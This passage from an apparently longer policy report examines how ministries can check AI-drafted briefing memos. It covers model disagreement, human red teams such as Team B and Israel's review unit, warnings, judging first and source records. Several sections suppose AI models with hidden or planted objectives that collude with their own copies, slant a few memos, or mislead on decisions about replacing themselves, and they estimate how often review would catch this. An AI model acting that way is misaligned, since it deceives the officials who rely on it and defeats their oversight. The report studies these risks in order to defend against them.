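This would be collusion even if the two copies never communicated. Each would act on the same aim, like the two sides in Gentzkow and Kamenica's trial example, who both preferred to keep the CIA's methods secret. Running the copies on separate computers would stop them from sending each other messages, but not from staying silent in this way.

Models could collude more easily if they recognised each other's work. In research that Ghanem cites, models that favoured their own writing could also recognise it. This preference is a bias, not evidence of a plan, but a model that recognises the work of another copy of itself has information it would need to treat that copy differently. Rewriting drafts in a standard style before review might make recognition harder, but it would not remove an aim that both copies already have.

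Models from different companies are less likely to have the same planted objective, because someone would have to tamper with each of them. But an attacker may be able to tamper with several at once by placing malicious text in public sources that many developers train on. Similar training could also produce similar unintended aims in different companies' models. None of these studies measured how likely that is, so a ministry shouldn't treat a low correlation between the models' ordinary mistakes as protection against collusion.

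### What disagreement is still good for

If two models give different answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong, and someone should check. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models gave the correct answer, but the vote often failed to pick it.

An official therefore learns more from examining a dissenting answer than from counting the models that gave a different one. If two answers say that a safety standard doesn't apply and a third cites a clause under which it does, a lawyer can read the clause. If the clause supports the third answer, that answer should outweigh the other two.

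The warnings have to be few enough for people to act on. The 15 models disagreed on 205 of the 305 legal questions, so a ministry that investigated every disagreement would have to check about two-thirds of the answers. Comparing only two or three strong models would probably produce fewer disagreements but miss more errors. An office should also ask each model the same question several times. If one model's answers differ from each other as much as they differ from another model's, the disagreement between the two models may be noise.

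Disagreement between models about a forecast can also show which assumption matters, like the one about steam generators in the debate over the nuclear plant. When the models all agree, the minister still needs another source of doubt, such as a person who formed a view before seeing the models' answers.

### Measuring independence before relying on it

An office can test two models on past questions whose answers it knows. Suppose each model gets 40 out of 400 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on about 4 questions, since 10% of 10% of 400 is 4. If both are wrong on 24, they share far more errors than chance would explain.

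Simply counting how often they agree would hide this. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will be right together or wrong together on 82% of questions, so high agreement is normal. A standard measure, on which Goel and colleagues build, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In this example, the models are both right on 344 questions and both wrong on 24, so their observed agreement is 92%. The result is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means complete overlap. Goel and colleagues refine the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives each answer.

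Ghanem proposes planting errors to test whether an AI reviewer fails independently of the AI drafter it checks. The proposal concerns software, but an office could adapt it to briefings. Analysts would remove an important objection from some old memos and record how often the reviewer noticed. They would also have experts search the drafter's own memos for real omissions, and record how often the reviewer had caught those. The reviewer's miss rate on the drafter's omissions, divided by its miss rate on the planted ones, should be close to 1 if the two models fail independently.

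Suppose the drafter omits something important from 10 memos in every 100, and the reviewer misses 20% of planted omissions. If their errors were independent, 2 of the 10 flawed memos would get past the reviewer. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of the drafter's omissions, 6 get past, and the ratio of actual to expected misses is 3.

The test's planted omissions may be cruder than real ones, which would raise the ratio even if the two models shared no blind spots. Using omissions from other analysts' real memos would make the comparison fairer. The calculation also leaves out any omission that the experts miss, so the true overlap could be worse than the measured one. Small samples give only rough estimates. With 50 of the drafter's omissions, a measured miss rate of 60% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 46% to 74%.

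Ghanem recommends separate results for each type of error, because a reviewer may reliably catch wrong figures but miss the same options the drafter missed. The office should keep the test memos secret, replace them regularly, and repeat the test whenever either model changes. British officials moved from Redbox to several commercial products within months, so a result for one pair of models may not stay useful for long.

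## What do human red teams and dissenters add?

Two models may pass a test of independence and still share a blind spot. People can look for objections outside the files a model searched. A reviewer of the nuclear memo could phone an engineer who has replaced steam generators, or remember that the last refurbishment ran four years late. Governments, and intelligence agencies in particular, were organising this kind of challenge decades before anyone used AI to draft a memo, and their results have been mixed.

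Organized dissent has mainly taken three forms. A devil's advocate argues against a particular draft or decision, regardless of their own view. A red team has a standing mandate to challenge an institution's plans or judgments. A rival team receives the same evidence as the official analysts and writes a competing assessment.

### Who appoints the challengers, and what they see

American intelligence gave no clear warning before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. William Colby, the CIA's director, wanted some automatic challenge to the consensus among analysts. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) traces what happened to the idea.

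In February 1975, Colby's deputy Samuel Wilson proposed letting the official who oversaw national intelligence estimates appoint a devil's advocate. The official would normally do this only for a paper that was unusually important, was clearly controversial, or would do serious harm if wrong. The advocate would be a senior officer who followed the paper through every stage of drafting and collected other people's dissents. Where a mistake could be very damaging, the advocate would help write a report to Colby or to the board of agency chiefs.

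Marchio found no record that Colby acted on the proposal. Many officials had opposed a formal system. Some argued that an advocate would drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knew the advocate was playing a role. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the analysts had no reason to believe. Richard Shryock, who ran reviews of past intelligence failures, wanted a challenger without deep knowledge of the subject, because an outsider would not share the analysts' preconceptions.

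After the same war, Israel created a standing red team inside Aman, its military intelligence directorate. According to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007), the office criticised the assessments of Aman's own analysts and sent its papers to Aman's director and all major decision-makers. It also wrote about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thought unlikely.

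The CIA set up its version, the Red Cell, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, then the director, gave the order to the head of analysis. The cell was instructed to provoke thought, not to give authoritative assessments. According to Clement's *The Early Years of Intel Integration*, the cell consisted mainly of the agency's own analysts and began with terrorism, but later covered most regions and subjects.

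The best-known rival team is Team B, which assessed Soviet forces in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, proposed the exercise, and George H. W. Bush, by then the CIA's director, agreed to it. Board members helped choose the team, which could examine the data available to government analysts.

### Team B

The board thought official estimates had been understating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) explains that there were really three B teams. Two worked on technical questions, which Marchio identifies as air defence and missile accuracy. These two teams had a real exchange of views with the government's analysts, and the committee judged their contribution constructive.

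The third team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. The committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The mandate was also one-sided. In the U.S. Department of State's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (1976), the team describes its task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the estimates had held. It had no instruction to look for a case that they were less ambitious.

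The debate was also unequal, because the agencies sent fairly junior specialists to face prestigious and articulate opponents. The organisers had agreed that Pipes's team would write alternatives to the new estimate, but the team spent much of its effort criticising old ones. Someone then leaked details, and a one-sided version reached the newspapers.

Three senators added their own views to the committee's report, and they disagreed about whether a biased team was a mistake. Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that when earlier estimates have gone wrong in one direction, it is reasonable to pick critics who disagreed with them. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had declined to say which side was right about the Soviet Union, and argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without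 asking whether it is accurate. He pointed out that the official estimators had wrongly predicted first that the Soviets would not try to match the number of American missiles, and then that they would not greatly exceed it.

Historians with access to later evidence have mostly found that Team B overestimated Soviet strength. If they are right, the board was correct that the earlier estimates contained mistakes, but the team it helped choose made new ones in the opposite direction. Team B had an audience, so its main problem was the errors in its analysis.

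The technical panels, which had narrower questions and more evidence that both sides could check, suggest a better use of rival teams. A ministry could ask a rival team for its own estimate of the nuclear plant's repair costs, instead of asking it to argue that the plant is a bad investment. The ministry should also choose team members who disagree with one another.

### The Israeli review unit before October 2023

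In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, most Israeli officials believed that the group was deterred. The head of the review unit in Israeli military intelligence challenged this belief four times, according to a Channel 12 report relayed in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. The officer sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, then repeated the argument at an annual strategy session and at a weekly debate before the head of military intelligence. The officer expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and the rival Palestinian Authority seemed to be recovering.

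This account comes from a letter the officer wrote two months after the attack, and the officer had an obvious interest in having been right. But two of the four warnings were widely distributed papers, which would be hard to invent. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* says that senior officials ignored both papers and that the unit had shrunk to a handful of staff.

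The challenge was right about the danger and reached its intended audience, but they did not use it. One reason may be that it was too general. The warnings reportedly gave no date, place or method of attack, so a commander who believed them would still have had to decide what to do.

Others in the system had more specific evidence. Lawfare describes an intelligence report warning that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took. Junior officers in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, say they flagged the report to senior officers, who ignored them. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that junior analysts and border sentries had raised the alarm more than once. None of these accounts connects the review unit's argument with the juniors' evidence. The argument and the evidence together would have made a much stronger case, which is a good reason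 to let a red team see raw reports and speak to the people who wrote them.

In 2007, Kuperwasser described the unit as staffed by experienced officers whose conclusions analysts took seriously. Analysts could also write "different opinion" memos against their own department, apparently without criticism from senior officers, but rarely did. He suggests that the official assessments may already have included their views. But he had run the division whose work the unit reviewed, and some analysts may have seen more risk in dissent than he did.

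*Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 INSS review of a history of the unit written with access to internal documents, gives a less flattering account. The unit's influence rose and fell over five decades with how much Aman's chief trusted its head. Its criticism strained relations with analysts, who could sometimes answer that the reviewers had missed details. The historians argue that the unit succeeds if it makes analysts compete over how to interpret the evidence, even when its own forecasts are wrong. That standard is sensible for routine work, but under it the unit could count as a success even though officials ignored its most important warning.

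A red team's right to send papers to ministers does not oblige anyone to answer them. A ministry could require the author of a memo, or the official who approves it, to reply in writing to the red team's main objection and to say what evidence would change the recommendation.

### The Red Cell

The CIA's Red Cell has been productive. A declassified report that Marchio cites, dated 13 March 2003, is number 107. If the numbering began at one, the cell had produced a report about every five days since its creation. Report 107 and a special memorandum five days later, both issued just before the United States invaded Iraq, considered what might happen if Saddam Hussein went into exile.

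The cell did not prevent the agencies from wrongly concluding that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2005, a commission that investigated the failure called for a formal system of contrarian analysis by groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups should not argue only for a harder line, which it considered a flaw of Team B.

Marchio calls the Red Cell a success and Clement says it plays an important role, but both accounts appear on the CIA's own website and neither gives an example of a decision that the cell changed. Secrecy may explain the missing examples, but without them outsiders can't tell whether officials used the reports or only found them interesting.

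### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate has a credibility problem that simple arithmetic makes clear. Suppose one memo in ten is seriously wrong. If an advocate must object to every memo, the fact that they have objected tells the minister nothing, and the chance that this memo is wrong stays at 10%. Now suppose a colleague objects only when convinced, which happens with 60% of the bad memos and 10% of the sound ones. After that colleague objects, the chance that the memo is wrong is

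(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.

A devil's advocate may supply a good argument, but it helps only if the minister reads and understands it. A busy minister who receives a contrarian paper every week will be tempted to treat it as routine. Reviewers could reduce this problem by adding an estimate of how likely the memo is to be wrong. After a few dozen memos, the ministry could compare those estimates with how often the memos were wrong.

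Laboratory experiments suggest that even assigned dissent is better than none. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that sought consensus with groups that used either a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which a second side builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions. Both methods led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were keener to keep working together. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on these methods, Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than relying on an expert's advice alone. A minister who receives a single recommendation from an AI is in a similar position to someone who has only the expert's advice.

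Sincere dissent seems to work better still. Nemeth and colleagues (2001) found that people who really held a minority view stimulated more and better solutions than people who had been told to argue for one. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that an assigned advocate who challenges powerful colleagues risks ostracism and can't represent objections that others have kept to themselves. A ministry should therefore look first for someone who already doubts the memo, and assign an advocate only if nobody does.

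### Structured analytic techniques

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts structured analytic techniques for challenging their own thinking. Marchio traces many of these techniques to the 1970s and suggests that agencies accepted them more easily than a devil's advocate because they were less confrontational.

One well-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. This should counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

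Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. The study tested only one technique, so it doesn't show that others fail, but it does show that a method can look rigorous without improving the answer.

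The technique would also do little to correct a slanted selection of evidence. If an AI supplies the studies on the nuclear plant, and seven of the nine favour life extension, an analyst can fill in the table correctly and still reach the AI's conclusion.

### When AI writes the draft

When an AI has done the research, giving a rival team "the same evidence" could mean giving it only the documents the drafting AI chose or the whole archive that AI could search. The team needs the whole archive and permission to look beyond it, as an opposing AI would.

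Reviewers may also ask an AI for help, and if that AI drafted the memo, the objections and the recommendation will come from the same source. Three reviewers who each ask it for the memo's weaknesses may get similar lists and take the overlap as confirmation. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that switching to another company's model would only partly solve this. At least one reviewer could start from the original documents and conversations with people who know the subject.

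Shryock thought challenges mainly served to remind analysts of what they might have overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. An analyst may remember the challenge when writing the next paper, but an AI will often start its next memo without that reminder. Unless someone changes the tool's instructions or search methods in response to repeated objections, the red team will keep finding the same omission.

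A harder problem is that AI can produce more memos than a red team can review. According to INSS's summary, historians of the Israeli unit already saw a small staff falling behind a growing mass of material while people placed more trust in automation. If a red team can examine five memos a week and its ministry produces 20, it covers 25% of them. If AI raises output to 100, coverage falls to 5%.

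Choosing those five at random would catch a common slant eventually. If the AI has slanted ten memos, the chance that the team examines at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%,

and over several months of such slant the team would almost certainly come across an example. But if a model with a hidden objective slants only three memos, the chance falls to 14%, and the team might still miss the slant when it reads one. Wilson's criteria from 1975 offer a better rule for choosing most of the memos, namely importance, controversy and the damage a mistake would do. A ministry could add any subject in which the AI or its vendor might have a stake, such as a contract to replace the model, and keep a few random checks for slant that nobody expected. It could also delay important decisions until the red team has finished, though this would give up some of the speed that made AI attractive.

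Over time, AI could leave ministries without people able to do this work. Junior analysts learn to spot a missing study partly by searching for studies themselves and having a senior colleague tell them what they overlooked. If they only edit AI drafts, they may write better memos this year but be poor reviewers in ten years. This is a prediction, and how quickly such skills would fade is unknown. A simple precaution would be to have juniors write some memos without AI and serve temporarily on the red team. Clement notes that analysts from other American agencies have done tours in the Red Cell.

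### An AI that dissents for the junior

Juniors with good evidence may also stay silent or be ignored. In an experiment with 96 Korean participants in 24 groups, Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI could help. Each group of three "seniors" and one "junior" used a 20-minute online chat to choose an employee to promote or a contractor to hire. The instructions nudged the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one. The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus.

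Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, GPT-4o added a counterargument about every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had proposed the design in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, hoping it would protect juniors from social pressure.

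When the AI only made its own counterarguments, juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and they felt less marginalised. They did not feel safer about speaking up. One junior said the AI's dissent made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

The private channel backfired, lowering juniors' sense of safety by 1.4 points compared with discussions without AI. Juniors also felt more marginalised and less influential. They reported more mental effort and time pressure, since they had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its turn. They typed somewhat more, but the increase was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

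The interviews suggest why. Seniors found the messages easy to dismiss, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors watched colleagues dismiss their ideas without knowing whose they were, whereas a junior who argues in person and loses has at least been heard. Some also disliked the AI's wording, and one wondered who would be responsible if an AI's message changed the decision.

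Only 12 juniors used each version, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Nobody seems to have repeated the result yet. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, earlier reported similar benefits from AI counterarguments in 12 groups, but the juniors' safety scores with the AI are identical in the two papers, which suggests that both describe the same people.

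Neither paper shows that the decisions improved. The tasks had no correct answer, and in the larger experiment the groups' final choices matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time. An AI dissenter could therefore leave a ministry's staff more satisfied with decisions that are no better, and satisfied staff may be less likely to keep objecting.

A ministry that uses an AI dissenter should label the AI's arguments as AI-generated and should not use the AI to disguise a person's objections. The junior officials in Unit 8200 had a specific report to show their superiors, and an anonymous paraphrase from a chatbot would have made that report easier to ignore. Officials in that position need a senior person outside their chain of command who will read the evidence, protect them from retaliation and take the objection to the decision-maker under a person's name.

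## Does it help to judge first or to be warned?

Opposing AIs, extra models and red teams all give the official another view to consider. A ministry could also change how the official receives the AI's advice, by asking for the official's own judgment first, warning that the AI may be trying to persuade, or limiting the form the advice takes. Researchers have tested several of these measures on large numbers of people, though not on officials reading memos.

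### Keeping human and AI judgments apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining a person's judgment with an AI's. In the usual one, the AI gives its answer and the person decides whether to follow it. In the alternative, a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. If they agree, their answer stands.

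The comparison used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The questions included whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether a video was a deepfake and whether an offender would be rearrested. Berger and colleagues took answers that people had given without AI and calculated what every possible pair of people would have decided together with the AI, so nobody carried out the procedure live.

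Separate judgments were more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. The advantage came from cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The AI was right and the person wrong in about 21% of cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13%. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it 34% of the time, while tie-breakers reached the AI's correct answer 71% of the time.

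| How the disagreement ends | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 (34%) | 10.4 (80%) | 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | 14.9 (71%) | 6.1 (47%) | 21.0 |

The middle column shows the procedure's weakness. People rejected wrong advice 80% of the time, mostly because they seldom changed their minds about anything. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because people and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same cases. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

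### When the AI chooses its moments to mislead

The advantage of separate judgments could disappear when a decision affects an AI's hidden objective. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time, that an honest AI is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 decisions, the person and the AI are both right in 56. The person alone is right in 14 and the AI alone in 24, and a tie-breaker settles 70% of those correctly. That makes

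56 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.7 × 24 = 82.6.

With ordinary advice, at the rates Berger and colleagues found, the person would be right in

56 + 0.80 × 14 + 0.34 × 24 = 75.4.

Now suppose the AI gives the wrong answer in each of 100 decisions about whether to replace it. In 30 cases the person is also wrong, so the two agree and nobody looks further. In the other 70, the tie-breaker is right 70% of the time, which gives 49 correct decisions. With ordinary advice, people would reject the wrong answer in 80% of those 70 cases and be right in 56.

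| Procedure | Correct with an honest AI | Correct when the AI always misleads |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 70 | 70 |
| One person who sees the AI's advice | 75 | 56 |
| A person and an AI, with a second person to break ties | 83 | 49 |
| Two people, with a third to break ties | 78 | 78 |

A ministry would probably not notice this loss in its overall results. If only one decision in a hundred concerned the AI's own future, the procedure that includes the AI's vote would still be right 82% of the time.

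The 80% rejection rate may be too optimistic, because the AIs in these ten comparisons offered a choice or a probability without arguing for it. If officials gave in to wrong advice as often as opponents gave in to Hackenburg's AI (48%), ordinary advice would leave them right in only about 36 of the 100 cases, compared with 49 with a tie-breaker who never hears the AI's argument. In this example, ordinary advice is safer than a tie-breaker only if officials reject more than 70% of wrong advice, because the tie-breaker is right 70% of the time.

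Neither arrangement protects well against an AI that picks when to mislead. When the AI or its vendor has a stake in the decision, the ministry would do better to give the AI no vote and use the last arrangement in the table. That arrangement would need a third person in 42% of such cases, but there should be few of them.

### Judging first in a ministry

Using a second person as a tie-breaker takes time, even when the AI is honest. Berger and colleagues found that a tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and they suggest saving senior experts for that role. The least accurate third of people did 17 points better with a highly accurate tie-breaker than with AI advice, but about a point worse with a tie-breaker as weak as themselves. The procedure also failed on fake hotel reviews when the AI's advice came with certain kinds of explanation. People spotted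 the fakes only 51% of the time on their own, so their tie-breaking was little better than chance.

A simpler option is for one official to record a judgment, read the AI's advice and then decide. People in the deepfake and rearrest datasets worked this way. Recording a judgment gives the official a position to defend, which helps when the advice is bad and hurts when it is good. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers sometimes differed from an AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%, after controlling for whether each answer was right. A confident minister may therefore resist the AI's advice whether or not it is correct.

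In all ten datasets, people could judge the case from something other than the AI's advice, such as the image of the lesion or the video. An energy minister can't inspect a nuclear plant's repair costs this way. If the AI wrote the only memo, any judgment the minister records after reading it is not independent, even if the AI's recommendation is hidden on the last page. The independent judgment has to come earlier in the briefing chain, from someone who has seen other evidence.

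*Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh that AlgorithmWatch published in August 2026, gives an invented example of how judging first might work. An official preparing a brief on traffic congestion uses the department's existing papers to list the people affected, their interests and the main trade-offs. The official sends the list to a manager before opening a chatbot and marks everything added afterwards. The manager later asks outside experts for their own proposals before showing them the AI-assisted shortlist. The guidelines report no test of this proposal.

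Judging first might also help officials keep their own skill at judging. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, compares AI tools that give a verdict immediately with tools that show the evidence and ask for the user's judgment first. In a study with a later follow-up, the difference was too uncertain to show that either approach left people better at checking new claims alone. Trattner also cites some evidence for the concern about lost skill, from a study of colonoscopy clinics. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over the same period could explain part of that fall.

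### Warning the reader

A warning is much easier to provide than a second judge. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. Participants gave their view on a political topic, talked to an AI instructed to change it, and gave their view again. Some first read a short general warning that language models can make honest mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

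In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the change in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points, and a longer version that also named the direction in which the AI would argue reduced it by 3.5. The two versions did not differ significantly, and both reductions were close to the threshold for statistical significance. Across both studies, the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

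Telling people which side the AI favored may have added little because an AI that argues for one side soon makes that obvious. A memo that misleads by leaving out relevant studies doesn't reveal its slant this way, so a specific warning might help more there, though neither study tested this.

A label that only identifies the author as an AI seems to do nothing to reduce persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a persuasive chatbot. The chatbot moved participants' views by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. It moved views by 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal.

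At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. A minister may not know that an AI drafted a memo, and would at least learn that from a label. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive either. On this evidence, a ministry that labels its memos "drafted with AI" should not expect officials to resist slant any better.

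Telling officials what an AI is trying to do requires someone who knows and is willing to say. If the aim arose in training, there may be nobody who can disclose it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a disclosure can also mislead. The general warning has an advantage because a ministry can issue it without knowing a particular model's aims.

Both teams measured views immediately after a single conversation. An official who sees the same warning above 20 memos a week may stop reading it, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect of disclosure could weaken with repetition. A ministry could save warnings for when they matter most. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom noticed a chatbot's manipulative messages but complied less after a just-in-time warning. But the ministry would need a way to tell which memos are suspect to time its warnings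 that well.

### Did the warnings also weaken good advice?

Orchinik and Rand's studies can't show whether a warning also makes people discount balanced advice, because every AI in them was instructed to persuade. Participants' trust in generative AI fell by less than a point on a 100-point scale, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning was fairly well targeted, but they leave its effect on accurate and socially useful persuasion to future research. People can also report as much trust in AI as before and still give less weight to the particular figures in front of them.

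Suppose an official's support for closing an unsafe plant stands at 40 out of 100, and an accurate memo would raise it to 52. If a warning halves the effect of every memo, support reaches only 46 and the plant stays open. The same warning would prevent a mistake if the memo were slanted. Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how many memos are slanted and how serious each kind of mistake is.

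The AI in these studies also mostly argued against what participants already thought. It could argue in the direction they leaned only if they were near the middle of the scale. The results therefore provide little evidence about sycophantic memos, which ministers have less reason to question because the memos confirm their existing opinions.

### Putting the evidence before the summary

The order in which a document presents its material can also limit an AI's influence. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 Americans rated four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash. After reading a product description, they read an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. The researchers wrote a positive and a negative version of each summary, both covering the same features.

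Summaries moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 when they came after. The reviews had a similar effect in either position, so they could correct a first impression from a summary, but summaries rarely corrected a first impression from the reviews. Negative summaries were more influential than positive ones, especially when they came first.

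Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. The AI summary had more effect than the reviews in about 28% of cases, but participants ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. An official's assurance that an AI summary made no difference is therefore weak evidence.

The participants were choosing products for an imaginary friend, and four short reviews take only a minute or two to read. A minister will not read nine cost studies before a two-page memo. The rule is more practical for analysts, who could read the main sources before asking an AI to summarise them. For the minister, a short table of the studies and their results could go above the memo's recommendation. Neither version has been tested in a ministry, and changing the reading order can't help if the AI chose which studies to include.

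### Limits on length and conversation

The best evidence for a cap on length is that AI was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited its responses to roughly human length and speed. They imposed both limits at once, in live conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what a word limit alone would do to a memo.

Capping a memo's length could also make slant worse, because a shorter memo has to leave more out. AlgorithmWatch mentions research in which asking chatbots to be concise made their answers less accurate. A ministry could limit the length of the argument for a recommendation but not the list of evidence, so that the limit is no reason to leave evidence out.

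Limiting the number of exchanges with a chatbot is only an idea so far, since none of these experiments randomly assigned people to shorter or longer conversations. A loose limit would probably achieve little, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved people by more than 12 points in conversations of two to six turns. Karsten Wildberger's usual four or five rounds with a chatbot would already fit within a six-turn limit.

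### Asking the same question in different words

Helming and Marsh recommend a "swap test", in which an official repeats a prompt with a different audience or concern and checks whether the recommendation changes. They suggest testing sources in a similar way, by attributing the same argument to different names and then to none. Germany's federal administration has given its staff related advice since March 2025. An annex to the *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*, guidelines available from the federal digital ministry (BMDS), says that language models are sensitive to wording and recommends trying several versions of a prompt. It also warns against leading questions, such as asking how many Berlin flats stood empty in 2022 and why rent control was to blame. A model may give reasons for a link between rent control and empty flats whether or not one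 exists.

AlgorithmWatch's own experiments show that rewording a prompt can reveal that an answer is unstable. Neither set of guidelines reports a test of whether officials who vary their prompts make better decisions.

Answers that stay the same across prompts also need care. In Helming and Marsh's traffic example, the staff try many prompts and shortlist the options that keep coming up. Their manager objects that the chatbot may have had too much influence on the list. The repeated options came from one system with one set of tendencies, so their agreement is even weaker evidence than agreement between different models with correlated errors. The guidelines advise treating similar answers as "shared influence", not consensus.

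Varying prompts also lets an analyst pick the most convenient answer, much as an advisor can run several analyses and report only the one that flagged a problem. If a model recommends extending the nuclear plant's life for one wording in five, an analyst who tries ten wordings has an 89% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, assuming the answers are independent. To prevent this, the ministry could have the analyst choose the ten wordings before seeing any answers, then tell the minister how many of the ten answers recommended each option.

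## Can sourcing rules and records expose AI influence?

If an analyst asks a chatbot the same question in ten different ways and passes on only the most convenient answer, nobody can find the other nine answers unless the office kept them. Provenance is the record of which sources, people, models and prompts produced a statement or document. A full record for a briefing would link each judgment to its sources, and each drafting step to a person or a model and its prompt.

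The nuclear memo includes the line "Extending the plant's life by ten years costs less than replacing it." The source might be a table in one cost study, and a reader given that source could check whether the study supports the line. The drafting record might show that a model found the study on 3 March, when an analyst asked it for the benefits of life extension, and that a colleague tidied the sentence the next day. Only the drafting record would show that nobody searched for cost overruns.

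American intelligence agencies have detailed rules about sources and have begun to write some about AI. The agencies' failure over Iraq shows why the sourcing rules matter.

### One source that looked like many

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Nearly all the evidence came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed what he said to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued nearly 100 reports based on it. An analyst searching the files would have found many reports that all relied on the same man.

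Colin Powell, then secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003 and cited three other human sources. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had declared a fabricator nine months earlier, but nobody had connected that warning to his reporting. Search teams found no such plants after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied.

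Footnotes alone would not have prevented this, because each report was a genuine document and an analyst could have cited a dozen of them accurately. Readers needed to know how many people the reports came from, and that the Americans had almost no direct access to the main source.

In 2004, Congress required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished intelligence. Congress already knew about the problem, because a Senate committee had published its criticism of the Iraq estimate that July. McMahon (2024) writes that the law incorporated findings of the commissions on the 9/11 attacks and on weapons of mass destruction, but the weapons commission did not report until March 2005, after the law had passed.

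### Directives 203 and 206

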